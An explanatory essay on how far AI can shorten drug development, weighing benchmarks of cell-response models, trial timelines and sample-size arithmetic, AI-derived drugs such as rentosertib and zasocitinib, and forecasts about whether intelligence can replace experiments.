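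In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues used 14 datasets to test whether each of 13 scores could separate a prediction known to be good from one known to be uninformative. Several popular scores did this badly. On the scores that passed, deep-learning models beat the averages and the linear model, and sometimes the additive formula too.

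*Where Simple Baselines Fail* suggests how both sides could be partly right. Simple methods almost solved about 40% of the cases it examined and did poorly on about 30%. Deep-learning models did better on the difficult cases, where they could predict which genes respond and in which direction, but not how strongly. Averaging over all the cases hides this advantage.

More recent tests still find serious weaknesses. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. None gave consistently good predictions for cell types it hadn't been trained on. The correlation between predicted and measured gene activity was above 0.95 for most datasets, but this is less impressive than it sounds because most genes barely change.

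*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, for pairs of genes the models had seen separately, every model identified on average fewer than 10 of the 50 most affected genes. For unfamiliar drugs, one model predicted the direction of change correctly for about 81% of the affected genes, but its predicted changes were less than a third of the real size. That might be enough to choose which drugs to test first, but not to choose a dose.

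*The Delta Gap* (2026) compares predictions of the change itself. A widely used model called GEARS reached a correlation of 0.08 with the measured changes. Using its predictions only to find similar experiments, then averaging the measured results of those experiments, raised the correlation to 0.21. If this method had always found the experiments with the most similar results, it would have reached 0.59. The measurements therefore contained much of the information needed, but GEARS's predictions were poor at identifying the relevant experiments.

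The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual competition for these models. In 2025, more than 1,200 teams tried to predict how reducing the activity of particular genes would affect stem cells. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* says the models didn't consistently beat simple methods on every metric, and that the best entries combined deep learning with ordinary statistics.

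The 2026 competition was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict responses in six cell lines after seeing only how those cells behave when left alone. This is closer to what drug researchers need, because they can't easily experiment on many of the cells inside a patient.

Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won Arc's virtual cell contest in November with a model that used the company's own measurements of genetic changes in more than 200 cell lines. The next six teams also drew on real experiments, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). Illumina's predictions were the best entered, but the win doesn't show that they were accurate enough to replace an experiment.

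A study of measurement noise suggests that better measurements may sometimes help more than measuring additional cells. Many current methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell, according to Cellular Intelligence, a company whose co-founder helped lead the study. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* adds that most of the data cover only short periods and a few types of cell, so they provide little information about how a tissue adapts to months of treatment.

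Cell models can already help researchers decide what to test. Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* describes a model that can run on one workstation and that, the company says, captures nearly 50% more of the real signal than a simple average. Google DeepMind and its academic partners used the model's predictions to find drugs that made resistant tumour cells more sensitive to an immune therapy, and confirmed the effect in the laboratory.

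### The safety tests that remain

Chemists can also use models to predict some kinds of harm before they make a molecule. For example, a drug that blocks certain liver enzymes can cause other medicines to build up to dangerous levels. In a 2026 competition, more than 270 entrants predicted how strongly 750 compounds would block four of these enzymes, without seeing the measurements. Inductive (2026), the company that won, says that the main obstacle to better models is getting data, because the experiments take weeks or months of expert work. Inductive sells such models and owns a large dataset, so it has an interest in saying this.

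Predicting one well-understood kind of harm is much easier than showing that a new molecule is safe for the whole body. Regulators generally expect companies to test a new drug in two animal species before giving it to people. Two weeks of dosing the animals can be enough to support a short first trial in people. If patients will take the drug for more than six months, companies usually need studies lasting six months in rodents and nine months in another species, although these studies can overlap with early human trials.

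These rules are beginning to change. A US law passed in 2022 lets companies use other evidence, including cell tests and computer models, in place of some animal studies. In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to reduce animal testing, starting with antibodies. Developers will still need measurements from people to show that the replacements predict harm in people at least as well as animal tests do.

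So far, computation has saved the most time in finding protein structures and designing new molecules. It has also reduced the number of molecules chemists need to make, but they still have to make the most promising ones, measure how they bind, and test them in cells and usually in animals.

Suppose AI cuts the time to a candidate from 39 months to 15, the midpoints of Insilico's ranges. If the safety stage still takes 12 months, the time from the programme's start to the first human trial falls from 51 months to 27, a speed-up of 1.9 times. A first trial may need only a few weeks of dosing in animals, so much of that year is spent making the drug, preparing the studies, examining tissue and writing reports. Halving the safety stage to six months would raise the speed-up to 2.4 times.

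## Clinical trials, where most of the time remains

Once a drug has passed its first safety studies in animals, the company can ask for permission to test it in people. This is usually the longest part of a drug programme. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) puts clinical development at 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024. Human trials normally have three phases, followed by a regulator's review:

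| Stage | Main question | People | Time | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe in a large group? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 58% |
| Review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | – | About 8 to 12 months | 91% |

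The sizes and times for the three phases come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The success rates come from an analysis by BIO, an industry group, covering 2011 to 2020. Multiplying the four rates gives 7.9%, so about one in 13 drugs that enter Phase 1 reaches the market. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* gives a similar figure of about 10%.

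The FDA's website lists its own success rates of 70%, 33% and 25–30% for the three phases. According to an older FDA article, these are shares of all the drugs that started Phase 1, so forecasters shouldn't multiply them together.

Even the longest times in the table add up to less than eight years. Much of the remaining time passes between trials, while companies decide whether to continue, raise money and prepare the next study. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that these gaps grew by three months in 2025.

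### What takes up the time in a trial

A trial has four parts, and AI can help with some much more than others:

| Part | What sets its length | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | How many suitable patients the hospitals see, and how many agree to join | Search medical records and pick better hospitals |
| Treatment and follow-up | How quickly the disease changes | Little, unless an earlier measurement can replace the final one |
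| Analysis | Checking the data and running the statistics | Most of the work |
| Administration | Contracts, ethics approval, manufacturing and decisions | Draft documents and help plan the next trial earlier |

Speeding up recruitment would probably save the most time. Applied Clinical Trials reports that recruitment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) reports that this increase came even though trials had become slightly simpler, with fewer rules about who could join. Cancer trials explain much of the increase because they tend to recruit slowly and made up a larger share of trials, even though they recruited faster than before.

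Recruiting patients for a trial can take years, even when the drug is well designed. Generate Biomedicines used AI to improve an antibody for severe asthma and is now testing it in two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each. The first patient received a dose in January 2026, but the company does not expect to finish recruiting until the first half of 2028.

The length of treatment depends on the disease. Psoriasis patients can have clear skin within 16 weeks, so a trial can measure the main result then. Alzheimer's disease progresses so slowly that trials often treat patients for 18 months before comparing the groups.

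### Why a small benefit needs many patients

Patients vary, so a trial needs enough of them to distinguish the drug's effect from chance. If the trial compares the averages of two equal groups, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference the drug makes and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. The other two numbers set the risk of error. Researchers commonly use z₁ = 1.96, which gives a useless drug a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference in either direction, and z₂ = 0.84, which gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula then simplifies to:

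n ≈ 16 × σ² / Δ²

Because Δ is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of patients. Suppose a lung disease reduces the amount of air patients can breathe out, the yearly loss varies with a standard deviation of 300 millilitres (ml), and the hospitals can recruit 12 patients a month between them:

| Yearly loss the drug prevents | Patients in each group | Both groups | Time to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
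| 100 ml | 144 | 288 | 2 years |
| 50 ml | 576 | 1,152 | 8 years |
| 25 ml | 2,304 | 4,608 | 32 years |

A company testing one of the weaker drugs would need many more hospitals. Using AI to help find a drug that works twice as well could save more time than better recruitment software.

### Rentosertib, from target to Phase 3

Insilico Medicine developed the drug rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that gradually scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about three to four years. Insilico used one AI system to identify the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to generate the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from starting the target search to choosing the molecule. It also describes a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, who tolerated the drug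 well.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| About August 2019 | Insilico starts looking for a target |
| February 2021 | It chooses the molecule |
| November 2021 | The first healthy volunteer takes a very small dose |
| June 2023 | The first patient joins the Phase 2a trial |
| June 2025 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the Phase 2a results |
| September 2026 | The first patient joins the Phase 3 trial |
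| October 2029 | The main Phase 3 results are due |

Phase 2a is a small, early part of Phase 2. In this trial, 71 patients at 21 sites in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main aim was to check safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives these results for the highest daily dose taken all at once, and for the placebo:

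| Group | Patients | Average change | 95% confidence interval | Patients with serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 ml | +10.9 to +185.9 ml | 7 |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to +75.6 ml | 3 |

The difference between the groups is about 119 ml, which would be very welcome if it were real and lasted. But combining the two confidence intervals gives a range of roughly −10 to +250 ml for the difference, so the trial doesn't rule out zero effect. By the sample-size formula, a trial with so few patients and as much variation as these intervals imply could reliably detect only differences of about 180 ml or more. Picking the best of three doses also tends to exaggerate the benefit.

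The safety results are also uncertain. The difference between seven serious cases and three could be due to chance in groups this small, but liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common adverse events that led patients to stop treatment.

The Phase 3 trial should give a much better answer. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China, treat them for 52 weeks and compare how quickly they lose lung capacity. If the groups are equal in size and the standard deviation is 300 ml, 320 patients are enough to detect a difference of about 95 ml. Fifteen months passed between the publication of the Phase 2a results in *Nature Medicine* and the first Phase 3 patient, which is longer than any patient will be treated in either trial.

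The trial's leader, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase 3 if all goes well. Three years looks too short, because the main results are due 37 months after the first patient joined. Treating the last patient takes 12 of those months, which leaves about 25 for recruitment, with each centre finding a suitable patient about once every four months. If AI halved recruitment time, the results would arrive after about 25 months instead of 37, making this trial 1.5 times faster, but they would still take a year even if recruitment were instant.

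The programme will have taken about 122 months by October 2029, and finding the target and molecule took only 18 of them. If that work had taken 54 months, as in the 2010 industry model, the total would have been 158 months. On this comparison, Insilico's discovery work made the programme about 1.3 times faster up to the main Phase 3 results. With Insilico's lower figure of 30 months for traditional discovery, the programme would be only 1.1 times faster.

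### Zasocitinib and its disputed label

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, is further ahead. The US company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, which uses the forces between a molecule's atoms and its target's atoms to estimate how strongly the two will bind. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds this way and identified zasocitinib in 2020. In 2022, the Japanese drug company Takeda agreed to buy the drug for $4 billion upfront, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda's zasocitinib proves 'top-notch' for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*.

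Takeda compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an existing pill, in two Phase 3 trials with 1,801 patients in total. Takeda (2026) reported the share of patients with clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks:

| Trial | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 71.4% | 32.1% | 10.7% |
| Second | 69.2% | 29.7% | 12.6% |

Serious adverse events affected 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib, 1.5% on apremilast and fewer than 1% on placebo. In another trial, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks. According to BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, Takeda said this was more than 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, an approved pill with the same target.

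A difference this large is easy to detect. A sample-size formula for yes-or-no results suggests that about ten patients in each group would have been enough to show that zasocitinib beats the placebo. But Takeda's application includes results from nearly 3,000 patients, partly because rare harms are much harder to find. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a company needs to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Amodei argues that strong drugs could pass through trials quickly, but the need to find rare harms limits how far his argument applies to pills that millions of people may take for years.

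The FDA has accepted the application for priority review, its faster track. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports an expected decision date of mid-March 2027, and the European Medicines Agency has also started a review. If the FDA approves the drug, approval will come about seven years after the compound was discovered.

BioSpace calls zasocitinib "AI-designed", but Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, has said that he wouldn't use the term "first AI-approved drug" for it. Whether there has already been a first approval depends on the definition:

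| What AI did | Leading example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Found a new use for an existing drug | Baricitinib for COVID-19 | Full US approval in 2022 |
| Helped choose among existing compounds | Mprosevir for COVID-19 | Conditional approval in China |
| Helped design a molecule, alongside physics-based simulation | Zasocitinib | Under review |
| Chose the target and generated the molecule | Rentosertib | Phase 3 |

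A forecast of when the first AI-designed drug will win approval should define "AI-designed drug" as a new molecule whose structure an AI system largely determined. AIAIAI.FYI, last updated on 18 November 2026, lists no such drug with full FDA approval.

Mprosevir doesn't meet this definition. Its developers at Westlake University in China first searched a collection of 49 billion compounds, each tagged with DNA, and found more than 100 promising ones. An AI model narrowed these to nine in a few days, and six of the nine worked well in laboratory tests, according to Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*. AI therefore saved the developers from having to test most of the 100 or so molecules, but people had made the collection, and the initial search was a physical experiment.

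Mprosevir took three and a half years from the discovery of the candidate to the end of its trials, which isn't unusually fast for a COVID-19 drug. COVID-19 trials can be short because most patients recover or get worse within weeks. Pfizer first made the main ingredient of its COVID-19 pill Paxlovid in July 2020 and received US emergency authorisation 17 months later. Pfizer had the advantage of earlier research on a related virus and the urgency of a pandemic, so the comparison doesn't show that AI slowed Mprosevir down.

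### How often AI-derived drugs succeed

The best-known count is *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), which covers drugs from companies that had built their research around AI. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded (88%, reported as a range of 80–90%). In Phase 2, four of ten succeeded.

These samples are small. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 97% for the Phase 1 rate and 12% to 74% for the Phase 2 rate. In Phase 2, AI-derived drugs could therefore be doing much worse than others or more than twice as well.

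The drugs also weren't a random sample, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out. Many AI companies choose targets that researchers understand well, which makes success more likely whatever software they use. A company also decides for itself whether to continue after Phase 1, so a firm that needs to impress investors may move a mediocre drug into Phase 2 and count Phase 1 as a success.

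Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives a later count for small drug companies over the most recent three years. The Phase 1 success rate was 75% for programmes that used AI, well above the rate for similar companies that didn't. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few drugs had finished Phase 3 to compare. IQVIA checked that each programme had used AI, which makes the count more reliable but keeps the sample small.

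Roland argues that if AI were only pushing weak drugs through Phase 1, more of them would fail in Phase 2, and this hasn't happened. That is some evidence that the Phase 1 advantage is real, although a small sample could easily hide a modest drop in Phase 2 success.

Both counts fit the same explanation. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the body absorbs the molecule and whether it is toxic, and AI models can learn to predict both from data on many earlier molecules. Phase 2 also tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and most of the programmes in IQVIA's count used AI to design a molecule for a known target. AI may therefore have to improve how well earlier tests predict results in patients before Phase 2 success rises.

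Several AI-derived drugs have already failed:

- DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was one of the first AI-designed drugs to enter human trials, in 2020. Its developers dropped it after Phase 1.
- BEN-2293, for eczema, was safe in a Phase 2a trial but didn't reduce itching or inflammation more than a placebo.
- REC-994, for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, showed encouraging signs on brain scans after a year. Recursion stopped developing it in 2025 because longer follow-up didn't confirm them.
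- VRG50635, for the nerve disease ALS, didn't get past an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports.

These cases show that a target or molecule chosen with AI still has to be tested in patients. They aren't evidence that AI made outcomes worse, because most drugs fail.

### Faster discovery compared with a higher success rate

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, with three for discovery and seven for everything else. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the programme takes eight years, making it 1.25 times as fast.

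Now suppose AI doubles the success rate but doesn't change how long any stage takes. If companies start trials of 100 drugs, 20 will win approval instead of the usual 10, but each successful drug will still take ten years.

Better odds can still bring a treatment to patients sooner if researchers try drugs for a disease one after another. With a 10% chance of success each time, they need ten attempts on average, but with a 20% chance they need only five.

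The current evidence supports a smaller gain. If AI raised Phase 1 success from 52% to 75% and nothing else changed, the share of drugs that get from Phase 1 to approval would rise from 7.9% to 11.4%, or 1.4 times as many approvals. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would double approvals, but neither count shows that AI has improved that rate. Roland says that AI's effect so far is on success rates at small companies and doesn't yet show in overall speed.

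### What simulated patients have replaced

Regulators already accept simulation for some narrow purposes. The most established example is a simulator of type 1 diabetes from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. People with this disease need insulin to control their blood sugar, and engineers wanted to build a pump that could choose the dose automatically. The simulator tests the pump's software in four steps:

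1. It creates a virtual patient by choosing values for properties such as body weight and sensitivity to insulin.
2. Equations calculate how meals and insulin change the patient's blood sugar over the next few minutes.
3. A simulated sensor, with realistic errors, sends a reading to the pump's software, which chooses a dose.
4. The cycle repeats, and the program records how often blood sugar becomes dangerously high or low.

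The simulator has 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. In 2008, the FDA accepted it in place of animal tests of insulin pump software, so engineers could quickly try a new version on all 300 and then apply to start a human trial. They still had to test the pump in people. This was a favourable case because researchers had measured in detail how sugar and insulin move through the body, and a sensor can measure the result every few minutes.

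FDA researchers have also simulated an imaging trial. Their VICTRE project, published in 2018, compared ordinary mammograms with a newer technique that combines X-ray images from several angles. They generated 2,986 virtual women, calculated how X-rays would pass through their breasts, and had a program look for tumours in the images. The newer technique did better, as it had in an earlier trial with real women and radiologists. The simulation needed no patients or radiologists and exposed no one to radiation. But it repeated a comparison whose answer was already known, so it tested the simulation method rather than supplying evidence that a regulator still needed. The virtual women also had no symptoms, medical histories or later health to follow, which a drug trial would require.

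Models can also make the control group smaller. In 2022, the European Medicines Agency supported a method from the company Unlearn for some Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials. A model learns from the control groups of past trials, then predicts how each new patient would do without the drug. Statisticians use these predictions to remove some of the variation between patients. If the predictions have a correlation of ρ with what actually happens, the number of patients needed becomes:

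New number = old number × (1 − ρ²)

If a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with patients' actual outcomes, a trial needs 25% fewer patients. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial would need 240 patients instead of 320, recruitment would take about 19 months instead of 25, and the trial would produce results about 1.2 times as fast. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the number of patients by only 9%. The trial still has a real control group, so a poor model reduces the savings but doesn't usually bias the result.

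Replacing the whole control group with records of untreated patients is riskier. In 2017, the FDA approved a treatment for a rare and fatal childhood brain disease based on a comparison of 22 treated children with the records of 42 untreated ones. Untreated children reliably lose the ability to walk, so the benefit was clear without a placebo group. With a disease that varies more, treated patients might do better only because they started out healthier or received better care.

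### Earlier measurements and the risk of approving useless drugs

A trial can also finish sooner if it measures something that changes before patients feel better or live longer, such as tumour size. Regulators call this a **surrogate endpoint**. It is different from a surrogate model, though both stand in for something slower. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company usually has to confirm the benefit in a later trial.

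This has worked well for some diseases. The amount of HIV in a patient's blood falls within weeks of effective treatment and is a good predictor of whether the patient will stay healthy, so companies could test new HIV drugs much faster.

In other cases, relying on an early signal has caused serious harm. Doctors once gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that can precede sudden death. When researchers tested the drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died over an average of about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo, a death rate more than twice as high.

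Cancer drugs often receive accelerated approval. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff reported in 2024 on 46 such approvals with more than five years of follow-up. Later evidence showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life for only 43% of them, although the FDA had converted 63% to full approval. Some of the other drugs may help patients in ways the trials missed, but many people took them without good evidence that they would benefit.

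AI could search large sets of patient data for better early signals. But to find out whether a signal predicts survival, researchers need data from patients whose survival is already known, preferably from trials of several drugs. Those trials may not exist for a disease with no effective treatment.

### Changes at the FDA

Under a 2025 plan, the FDA aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. In December 2025, the agency proposed letting companies that develop certain antibodies shorten or skip the usual six-month studies in monkeys. This would save money and animals but less time, because these studies can overlap with early human trials.

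In June 2025, the FDA announced vouchers intended to cut its review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two. Cutting a 12-month review to two months would make a ten-year programme about 1.1 times faster. Reviewers would also have less time to find problems in the data.

In January 2026, the agency published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which let a company combine a new trial with relevant earlier evidence. If the earlier evidence were worth 44 patients in each group, a trial would need only 100 per group instead of 144. Promising early results tend to be exaggerated, as rentosertib's may be, so a company that gives them too much weight will overestimate its drug.

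The FDA's leaders also said early in 2026 that the agency would normally accept one large trial with supporting evidence, where it had traditionally asked for two. How risky this is depends on how many of the drugs that reach Phase 3 really work. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, but only about a 0.06% chance in two. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter final trials, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works:

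| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Useful drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One | 450 | 12 or 13 |
| 500 | Two | 405 | Fewer than 1 |
| 50 | One | 45 | About 24 |
| 50 | Two | 40 or 41 | Fewer than 1 |

If half the drugs work, relying on one trial instead of two lets through 45 more drugs that work, but also about a dozen more that don't. If only 5% work, about a third of the drugs that pass are useless. Supporting evidence should lower this share, but only if it comes from tests that predict results in patients. Requiring only one trial may also save less time than expected, because companies often run their two Phase 3 trials at the same time.

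## Forecasts of how far intelligence can replace experiments

Many forecasts about science concern AI far more capable than the systems that helped to design rentosertib and zasocitinib. The people who make these forecasts agree that some experiments will still take time, but they disagree about how many. Most of the dispute comes down to four questions:

- how much unused information existing data hold
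- how many rounds of experiments have to follow one another
- how far simulators will improve
- how quickly institutions can change.

### Learning more from existing data

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect great intelligence to remove much of the need for experiments. They argue this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do accept a limit like the one in Amdahl's law, and compare research to a shopping trip, where a faster car shortens the journey but not the time spent in the shop.

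But they think the limit is looser for research than for shopping, because a good thinker can also reduce the time spent on experiments. Some of their methods, such as running many quick tests in parallel or combining several tests in one, are already common in laboratories. They also suggest three more ambitious ones:

- **Use old observations.** The answer may already be in the data.
- **Build a faster instrument.** Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, a researcher might order one bacterium that makes them all.
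- **Prepare for every answer.** An engineer with ten plausible theories can sometimes build a device that works whichever is true, and skip the test.

Preparing for every possible answer works better for a machine with spare capacity than for a patient, because a patient given ten drugs would get the side effects of all of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare software with space probes as evidence that thinking can replace trials. Programmers test constantly because a test costs almost nothing, while the builders of a probe work hard to get it right before launch. The comparison shows that people plan more when trials are expensive, but engineers also spend years shaking, heating and freezing a probe on the ground before launching it.

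Their main historical example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They say astronomers took eight years to test the theory on new data, by measuring how the sun bent starlight during the eclipse of 29 May 1919. In their view, the wait did not delay real progress, because careful physicists could already tell the theory was right. The theory explained why Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts.

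The eight years run from 1911, when Einstein first published a testable figure for the bending. That figure was about half the correct one, which he reached in November 1915 when he completed the theory, so the finished theory went untested for three and a half years. A German expedition had gone to Crimea to photograph an eclipse in 1914, but the First World War stopped it. Good photographs would have contradicted Einstein's 1911 figure.

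Einstein corrected his mistake by reasoning alone, without a new measurement, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But one of the best physicists in history had first published a plausible argument that led to the wrong number, and anyone who skipped the test in 1911 would have relied on that number.

Astronomers had recorded Mercury's movements for well over a century, so the data were available. In 1859, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used them to argue that an unknown planet was pulling on Mercury. The same kind of reasoning had led him to Neptune in 1846, but this time there was no planet, and he had fit a wrong explanation to data that contained the answer.

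Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with satellites could have tested relativity in less than a day by comparing clocks. This is true, since the clock on a GPS satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day, which an atomic clock can easily detect. But nobody had atomic clocks or satellites until the 1950s.

Gravity is also a favourable case because a few equations describe every planet and star. Biology has no such equations, so a biological example is a better guide to medicine. Amodei points out that scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

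Some of that delay was a failure to use existing information. Researchers noticed the strange repeated DNA in 1987, and by 2005 several groups had compared the stretches between the repeats with databases and found that many matched viruses. A more capable reader might have seen this sooner, but only after other biologists had sequenced the viruses. Laboratory work then showed in 2007 that the system protects bacteria, and in 2012 that its cutting protein could be aimed at a chosen piece of DNA. Better thinking could probably have shortened this 25-year process by years, but the sequencing and laboratory work would still have taken time.

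For many tasks, the relevant data may not exist. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that even an AI that learns from very few examples gains nothing if there are no relevant examples. Reed notes that the internet contains plenty of writing about most kinds of work but few records of the work itself. Programming is an exception because the code online is the work itself. He compares the usual way of training language models to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

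Reed says his claim about the data that companies hold is partly a guess. He also writes mainly about business and politics, where results depend on what other people want. His argument applies less strongly to biology, which has large databases of real measurements, although laboratories rarely publish their failed experiments.

### How many rounds have to follow one another

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, aimed to read all human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to show how clever people remove bottlenecks. They say the project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and that improved methods let researchers map most of the genome in the final two years.

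The fastest progress came earlier, when laboratories produced most of a rough draft in about 15 months in 1999 and 2000. They then spent nearly three years filling gaps and correcting errors. The speed of the draft still supports the claim that better methods can greatly speed up physical work. But the whole project took 13 years instead of the planned 15, which is only 1.15 times as fast, and the planners had already counted on better machines.

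Reading DNA can also be split into tasks that mostly don't depend on each other's results. One laboratory can work on chromosome 7 while another works on chromosome 12. A drug programme can't run its final trial alongside the earlier ones, because it needs their results to choose a dose.

Amodei gives serial dependence more weight. He borrows an idea from economics, the marginal return to an input, which is the benefit of adding a little more of it. Hiring more pilots doesn't help an air force that has run out of planes, and in the same way more intelligence may not help a project that lacks something else. He lists five things that could be lacking or get in the way:

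| Limit | Amodei's example | What intelligence could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Invent methods that avoid the slowest experiments |
| Need for data | Particle physicists can't choose between theories | Help build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems | Very little |
| Constraints from people | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Help improve the system |
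| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Despite these limits, he expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. The period starts when "powerful AI" arrives, which he defines as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and can direct laboratory work.

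He bases his reasoning on a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR and new kinds of microscope. He estimates that biologists make about one a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the projects were small and cheap. He concludes that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

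The argument is plausible, but successful scientists also attract more money and better students, so skill alone doesn't explain their repeated success. Even if AI made these discoveries ten times as often, medicine would advance ten times faster only if the work that turns them into treatments kept up.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, although he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. That might look inconsistent, because 1,000 years in ten is also an average of 100 a year. The difference is latency. He thinks some experiments and hardware need a fixed number of attempts, whatever happens in parallel. A simple version is:

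Progress = rate × (time − initial delay)

If the first results take two years to arrive and science then advances by 125 years' worth of progress each year, there will be no results after one year but 1,000 years' worth of progress after ten.

### How far more computing can improve simulators

A good enough simulator would make whole rounds of experiments unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares mention robots that learn entirely in simulation, and OpenAI trained a robotic hand this way. But the band gap calculation shows why forecasters can't assume that a very intelligent AI will have enough computing power to simulate everything it needs to.

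*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that chips could still improve by a factor of about 100 with the current kind of technology, and by about a million if they approach the minimum energy needed to erase a piece of information.

A million times more computing power would let the exact grid calculation for table salt include only two more electrons, but it would let the more practical GW method handle about 32 times as many electrons as it does now.

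Forethought also estimates that better software could raise effective computing power by a factor of about ten trillion. This figure refers to AI systems getting more ability out of the same chips, so it doesn't imply that anyone could solve the equations of chemistry ten trillion times faster.

AI may not need exact solutions, though. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without simulating every electron, and engineers can choose materials that a simulator handles well and add a safety margin. Doctors have less freedom because they can't choose patients who are easier to simulate. Simulators may therefore replace experiments sooner in engineering than in medicine, even if AI finds better approximations in both.

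### How quickly institutions can change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the outside world will slow AI down much more. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, presents their case. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, whose large effects took decades to arrive.

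Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades. Both improved through practice and correction. AlphaZero could practice in simulation without harming anyone, but developers of self-driving cars had to expand road tests gradually because a driving mistake can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people, from drug tests to economic policy, and doubt that societies would or should let such experiments grow quickly.

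In his slides based on the paper *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into three kinds. Chess players are limited by how much they can calculate, which computers can easily overcome. Writing has intrinsic limits. Medical researchers are limited by existing knowledge, and more calculation doesn't supply the missing facts.

One of their examples is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Use in hospitals exposed the problem, but a careful reviewer might have found it from the list of inputs. The case therefore also supports the view that better reasoning could replace some trials.

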